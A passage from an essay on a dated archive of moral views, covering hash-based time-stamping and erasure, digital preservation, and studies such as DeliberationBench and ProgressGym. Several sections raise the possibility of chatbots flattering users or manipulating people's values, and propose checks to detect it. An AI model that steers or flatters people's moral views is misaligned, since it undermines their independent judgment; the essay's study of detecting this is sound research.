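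Renewal cannot protect secrets in the same way. If a thief copies encrypted interviews in 2027 and the encryption fails in 2035, the thief can then read them, even if the archive re-encrypted its own files in 2030. Records under a 50-year embargo should preferably stay on machines with no internet connection, even if they are encrypted.

### Erasing one record

If the nurse exercises her right to erasure, the archive can delete her record and leave its hash, a, in the tree. The proofs for the other three people still work, because they use only a or the combined hash ab. Gondrom and colleagues make the same point about deletion in their standard.

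But a plain hash can reveal a short answer. Suppose a file held only the nurse's verdict and confidence, with four possible verdicts and 101 levels of confidence. Anyone who knew the file's layout could hash all 404 combinations in a moment and see which one matched. Longer records are harder to guess, though someone with an old draft or a leaked transcript could still use the hash to confirm that it was hers.

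The solution is to generate a long random value for each record and hash the two together:

a = hash(random value, record)

The archive stores the value with the record and destroys both on request. Without the value, nobody can test a guess at the record's contents. Each value has to be independent of the others and of the record. The forum post suggests computing the values from the content and a single secret shared across the organisation. That keeps records private while the secret is safe, but it doesn't work for erasure, because anyone with the secret could recompute the nurse's value from a guess at her answer.

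The same technique allows partial disclosure. If the verdict, the written reasons and the audio each have their own random value and place in the tree, the archive can prove the date of the verdict without releasing the reasons. Deletion must cover every backup and any copy of the random value that the archive gave to a researcher. When the archive next renews its stamps, it leaves the deleted record out of the new tree.

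### Keeping the files readable

In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, by making a new survey of the country. About a million people took part, many of them schoolchildren who wrote about daily life where they lived. The BBC published the results on two laser discs that needed a special player and a particular kind of computer. By 2002 few working machines remained, and hardly anyone could read the discs, while the book from 1086 was still legible. The data on the discs was intact, so checking it against a hash would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan rescued the material by writing software that imitated the old computer.

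The usual guide to avoiding this is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a model that space agencies developed and that later became an international standard. It distinguishes the files interviewers submit, the fuller package an archive preserves, and the version the archive gives readers. Intended readers must be able to understand the preserved package without asking the people who made it.

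| What OAIS requires | For the nurse's record |
|---|---|
| Content | Audio, transcripts and completed fields for both sessions |
| Information for interpreting the files | A codebook explaining that, say, 2 means "not wrong"; descriptions of the file formats; the question in every language used |
| Reference | A permanent identifier |
| Context | Why the archive asked her, and the link between her two sessions |
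| Provenance | The interviewer's code, everyone who has held the files, and every conversion |
| Fixity, or evidence that nobody has altered the files | Hashes, stamps and the random value |
| Access rights | Her choices on the consent form |

OAIS lists an archive's responsibilities but leaves many practical choices open. Open formats, whose specifications anyone can read and implement, are much safer than formats that one company controls. Plain text suits transcripts, and FLAC, an open format that loses no sound quality, suits recordings. Converting a file from an obsolete format changes its hash, so the archive should keep the original, record how it made the conversion, and time-stamp the new version separately.

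Codebooks and translations need as much care as the answers. A reader in 2050 may not know what a ward sister was or how dairy farms worked in 2026, and an outsider could miss much of the meaning of a Māori transcript if its explanations were lost. Every few years, staff should ask newcomers to interpret a sample of records using only the stored files, then add explanations of whatever the newcomers could not work out.

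At least three institutions should hold copies, preferably in different countries and with different funders. If one cloud company held the three copies, a single decision or error could remove them all. Starling Lab warns that dominant providers have "outsized control over if and how data is stored", but the alternative it tried was a storage network that had been running for only 19 days. A network that new should hold only an extra copy. Each institution should recompute the hashes every year. If a copy's hashes no longer match the originals, staff can replace it from a good copy.

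All this costs far more than the stamps. The forum post put the cost of stamping the Internet Archive's contents at five figures a year, and a commenter thought it would take at least one full-time engineer, at $130,000 to $250,000. A moral archive would need such an engineer and people who understand the interviews. If an endowment earned 3% a year after inflation, paying one $200,000 salary indefinitely would take about $6.7 million. A small project is unlikely to raise that much, so it would do better to deposit its files with a national library or an established data archive from the first year, while it can still pay staff to answer questions about them.

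## Comparing later moral views with the archive

A reader in 2050 who trusts the archive's dates may find that most people have changed their moral views about calves since 2026. That reader will want to know whether people learned something or AI systems persuaded them to adopt a mistaken view. Researchers already face this problem with political opinions, and one group has used old deliberative polls to address it.

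### Old polls as a standard for chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether chatbots change people's views in the same directions as deliberative polls did. People who disagree about taxes, and therefore about which way a chatbot should push opinion, may still agree that a balanced briefing and a discussion with opponents are a fair way to change someone's mind. It is therefore somewhat reassuring if a chatbot moves people the way the polls did, and a shift in the opposite direction should be investigated.

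The standard comes from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all.

| Subject of the poll | Participants | Proposals used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits (America in One Room, 2019) | 523 | 9 | Tax the wealth of the richest people every year |
| Climate and energy | 962 | 12 | Eliminate emissions from coal, ideally by 2035 |
| Democratic reform | 582 | 8 | Fine people who do not vote |
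| Generative AI | 393 | 36 | Let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots |

The researchers recruited 4,088 other Americans through Prolific. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and then rated the proposals again. A randomly chosen quarter of them talked about travel instead. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, and the policy conversations averaged about ten minutes.

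About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. Chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 2% of the time for the questions from the three America in One Room polls (p = 0.02) and 1% of the time for the questions on generative AI (p = 0.01). These p-values suggest that the association is real, but they don't measure how strong it is.

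The travel group showed no such association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so Hewitt and colleagues attribute the resemblance to discussing the topic. They are probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large as the other, so its averages were noisier and an association was harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be better evidence.

Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not reduce disagreement. The standard deviation of people's ratings, a measure of how widely they differ, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room questions and by 0.10 on the AI questions. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was effectively unchanged with the chatbots (up 0.03). The rise in the standard deviation was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07),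 so it is safer to conclude that the chatbots failed to reduce disagreement than that they increased it.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a political opponent to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that people in a discussion group all hear the same arguments, while each chatbot user hears a different selection. Either way, someone who compared only the average shifts would have missed the difference.

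#### Why not train chatbots to match the polls?

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt advise developers against using the benchmark to reward a model for moving users exactly as far as the polls moved people. They point out that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. It could also inform people better than the poll did and lead them to the opposite conclusion, in which case the developer would penalize it for doing well. They add that another random sample of people might have changed their minds differently. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning, but do not treat a perfect one as the goal.

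The standard also goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out the immigration proposals, which had produced some of the largest shifts in the original poll, because the relevant facts had changed since 2019. Participants in that poll had also moved much of the way back towards their old views within ten months. A developer who trained a model on the results would steer millions of users towards opinions that a few hundred Americans held briefly.

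A moral archive could support the same kind of comparison if its builders repeated the same deliberative polls on moral questions every few years. It would be useful as a warning for the same reasons, and no more suitable as a target.

### ProgressGym and the archive of 1850

A standard from 2019 is only slightly out of date, but deferring to a much older one could be disastrous. An archive that opened in the United States in 1850 would have collected many calm and sincere defences of slavery. If the generations that followed had deferred to it, they would have abolished slavery later or not at all. People in 2026 presumably hold some views that will look as bad, and an archive would preserve those too.

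In *ProgressGym*, Qiu and colleagues raise this worry about AI systems, which learn from the preferences of people alive today. They propose that AI should learn how moral views change over time, and built a set of tests for this from 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for the people of each period.

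Each model answers 5,104 questions about morality and worldview, and a program condenses the answers into a profile of 19 numbers. The closeness of two profiles is their cosine similarity:

similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of first profile × length of second profile)

The length of a profile is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means that the two profiles have the same proportions. The tests then move through the centuries one at a time and set an AI model three tasks:

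1. **Follow.** The AI model learns from the current century's historical model and scores points for matching its profile.
2. **Predict.** The AI model gets the same information but scores points for matching the profiles of later centuries, with more weight on the more distant ones.
3. **Coevolve.** The AI model's answers also help train a simulated population. The score depends on how close that population comes to the values of later centuries, so an AI model that holds it back does badly.

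Qiu and colleagues compared training on the current century's preferences with two ways of forecasting. One extends the latest change in a straight line for a century, and the other fits a curve to recent changes and projects two centuries ahead. The table gives each approach's best score. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| Training target | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
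|---|---|---|---|
| Current century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curved forecast | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did not improve results on the prediction task, where it should matter most. The curved forecast did slightly better on the third task, but Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory. They also say that the historical models reflect past values only weakly. On some basic moral questions, the profiles hardly differ between centuries, perhaps because those values were stable, or perhaps because Llama 3 had already learned modern ones. If the profiles barely change, a model can score well by predicting no change. The texts are also almost entirely in English, and extending a trend cannot produce a moral concept that nobody has thought of yet.

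*ProgressGym* measures progress by closeness to later values. This gives the right answer about slavery because the later view was better, but if AI systems corrupted people's values by 2100, the same measure would count the corruption as progress. Treating later values as the target is a moral assumption, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress.

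The objection about 1850 is therefore a good reason not to obey an archive, but it does not show that we should obey later views instead. Its force also depends on whom the builders would have interviewed. About one American in seven was enslaved in 1850, so a random sample of all adults would have included many enslaved people. An archive of only respectable opinion would have left out their testimony, which was the best evidence against that opinion.

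### How much authority old judgments deserve

John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", recorded his own change of view on the slave trade. He captained slave ships in the early 1750s and kept journals of the voyages. In 1788 he published a pamphlet that condemned the trade and confessed his part in it. He wrote that he had felt no scruples while he worked in the trade and that no friend had suggested any.

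On Elgin's position, initial commitments keep a presumption in their favour, so Newton could have held his early view until he had a reason to give it up. By 1788 he had several, including the deaths of captives and sailors and the way the trade hardened the men who worked in it. The presumption therefore allows a person to reach the right answer, but may delay them. Newton had seen most of these things by 1754, and a presumption in favour of a comfortable view gives a person little cause to look for reasons against it. The presumption also applies only to the person who holds the judgment, so it gives people reading his journals today no reason to favour his early view.

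DePaul gives initial judgments no special weight, so Newton was free to abandon his as soon as reflection suggested it. Knight defends this position in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, rejecting the assumption that people begin an inquiry with as much moral truth as they will ever have. DePaul criticizes the conservative alternative by remarking that once the initial judgments are fixed, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. An archive and a capable AI system would now make this a practical proposal. But a machine that only made Newton's judgments of 1754 more consistent might well have recommended cleaner ships rather than an end to the slave trade.

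DePaul's position is problematic because it treats a conversion in the opposite direction the same way. Suppose an opponent of the trade had spent a month with an eloquent plantation owner and come away in favour of it. If the old judgment has no weight, the change itself is no cause for concern. Knight would require the convert to consider other people's views and seek experiences that offset any bias in their upbringing. This would help, but a very persuasive AI system could influence which views and experiences the convert encountered.

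A third position is that an old judgment has no authority, but a departure from it needs explaining. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests something similar for two people who reflect carefully and reach different conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks they should find out whether they diverged in their first judgments, their later revisions or the principles they considered, and ask who decided better at that point. The same questions apply when one person's judgments differ between two dates.

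Newton's change stands up well to this. He no longer earned his living from the slave trade, abolitionists had made people discuss it, and he was paying attention to suffering he had once taken for granted. The convert's explanation, a month spent with people who held only one view, is much less reassuring. But deciding which explanations discredit a change requires moral judgment. A slave trader in 1788 could have dismissed Newton's change as religious enthusiasm.

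The third position seems the best of the three for an archive, but it should also allow that a lack of change can need explaining. If views on a disputed practice stay the same for decades while every chatbot repeats them, that may be the lock-in Qiu and colleagues fear.

Old judgments may still deserve a little more weight than this. The encyclopedia describes an argument that philosophers should use the public's judgments about particular cases, because philosophers' own judgments are not independent of their principles. If AI systems shape both the principles and the judgments of people in 2050, answers from 2026 would offer a partly independent check. Independent answers can still be wrong, as Newton's early view shows, but a moral theory that conflicted with nearly all of the 2026 answers would need a very good argument.

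### Telling learning from manipulation

Suppose the share of people who think it is wrong to separate calves from their mothers early rises from 40% in 2026 to 70% in 2040. Good sampling and repeat sessions can show that the rise is more than chance or ordinary wavering. Researchers then have to work out what led people to change their views.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, includes guidelines for deciding whether AI has distorted a person's values. A change does not count as distortion if the person has reflected on the AI's view and feels that the new position authentically represents their values, or if AI corrected a factual mistake and the person's values adjusted naturally. Both exceptions are sensible, but the first relies on how the person feels, and successful manipulation could produce the same feeling. Dated records allow some further checks.

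One check is whether the person learned a new fact. The nurse said in 2026 that proof that calves are healthier with their mothers would change her mind. If researchers publish such proof in 2031 and she then changes her verdict, she has done what she said she would. But Newton would fail this check, because he had known most of the relevant facts for over thirty years. The check would also pass someone whom an AI system had misled with true facts from only one side.

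Interviewers can also ask people for their reasons, with no device in the room. They can raise an objection, then ask about a related case the person has not discussed with a chatbot, such as separating puppies from their mothers. Someone who has only absorbed a verdict will probably struggle. But a persuasive system supplies fluent reasons along with the verdict, so some manipulated people will do well. Others will do badly even though they have learned something. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women. The film may correct a bias in his outlook without giving him an argument he could repeat.

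A third check is whether people who held the old view endorse the new one after rereading their earlier answers. Newton in effect did this in his pamphlet. But this check can mislead, because people may keep a view they were manipulated into, as they did after researchers told them about the biased autocomplete, or reject a better view because they profit from the old one. Many slave owners never endorsed abolition. In Britain, most of the pre-war generation still did not find homosexuality justifiable in 2022, but it would be absurd to conclude that someone had misled the country into accepting it. Builders could also ask people in 2026 which kinds of future influence on their views they would accept, such as a documentary, a debate or a month of talks with a chatbot. Their answers would predate the change, though nobody can foresee every kind of influence.

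The last check is whether people's views change in a similar way without AI. *DeliberationBench* is one version of this check, and another compares chatbot users with people who avoid AI. If support for a view rises from 40% to 70% in both groups, chatbots are less likely to be the cause. But people who avoid AI are an imperfect control group. Even if chatbots did change people's views, that would not prove manipulation, because the users might have become better informed.

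Failing one check therefore proves little, but some combinations of failures would be worrying. Suppose the change occurs mainly among users of one chatbot, the facts they named in 2026 still hold, and they cannot apply their new reasons to puppies. That would justify investigating the chatbot, including its instructions and a sample of its conversations. It would not show that the new view about calves is wrong, since people can be manipulated into believing something true.

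### Why simulated respondents cannot replace the records

Readers in 2050 will want to ask questions that nobody asked in 2026. They will be tempted to have a language model answer as the nurse, or as a thousand people like her, and to treat its answers as if they came from the archive.

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested simulated respondents against the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters' opinions. They divided the survey's respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and told GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to answer as a member of each group, such as a Hispanic Roman Catholic man with a graduate degree. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of real people who chose it.

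The simulated groups were far too uniform. In 40% of the real groups, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer on abortion. With GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, that happened in 80% of groups. On policy towards unauthorised immigrants, the figure was 30% for real people and close to 100% for all but the smallest model. The two smaller Llama models came close to the human figure on abortion, though their answers still varied less overall than people's did.

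The real difference is probably larger than these numbers. The survey had 6,475 respondents, an average of about 16 per group. Small groups must have made the real respondents look more uniform than the populations they came from, since a group of one person, for example, can't show any disagreement.

Li and colleagues think the models favour the commonest answer because that maximises the chance of a match:

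chance of a match = sum of (share of people who hold each view × probability that the model gives it)

If 60% of a group hold one view and 40% another, a model that answers in those proportions matches a random member 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the majority view matches 60% of the time but leaves out the minority view. This incentive applies to only part of a model's training. Basic training on text penalises overconfidence, so it should encourage realistic proportions. Later training that rewards one preferred answer is more likely to make models leave out minority views.

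The models' answers for subgroups were also inconsistent with their answers for the whole group, whereas in a real survey the first must combine to give the second. When Li and colleagues specified only sex, race and education, GPT-4 mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When they added religion, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. A historian using simulated respondents could therefore get either result by changing how much detail to include.

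Newer models may do better, and the study covered only two American policy questions. A simulation based on the nurse's full interview would also draw on much more than four facts about her. But even a person's own answers are a limited guide. Keswani and colleagues trained simple models on each participant's choices between kidney patients. Prediction errors were 5–16% higher for participants whose choices and apparent reasoning had both been unstable than for stable participants. Errors for the unstable group also grew over the sessions, which spanned at most two weeks.

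Simulated groups also lack variety. In *Can LLMs deliberate?*, deliberating groups of language models scored 6.5 for diversity of perspective, compared with 18.8 for human groups. Discussion brought the people's views closer together but spread the models' views further apart.

Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users to screen each new chatbot, and to run an experiment with people when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would be much cheaper than testing every chatbot on thousands of people. But simulated users might miss changes in the spread of opinion, where the chatbots differed most clearly from the polls.

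A simulation of the nurse could still suggest questions to ask living people, or help a reader find relevant records. Builders should store its answers separately from the archive's records and label them with the model and the material used to create the simulation. They should also keep some real answers out of its training material, so that later readers can check the simulation's answers against them.
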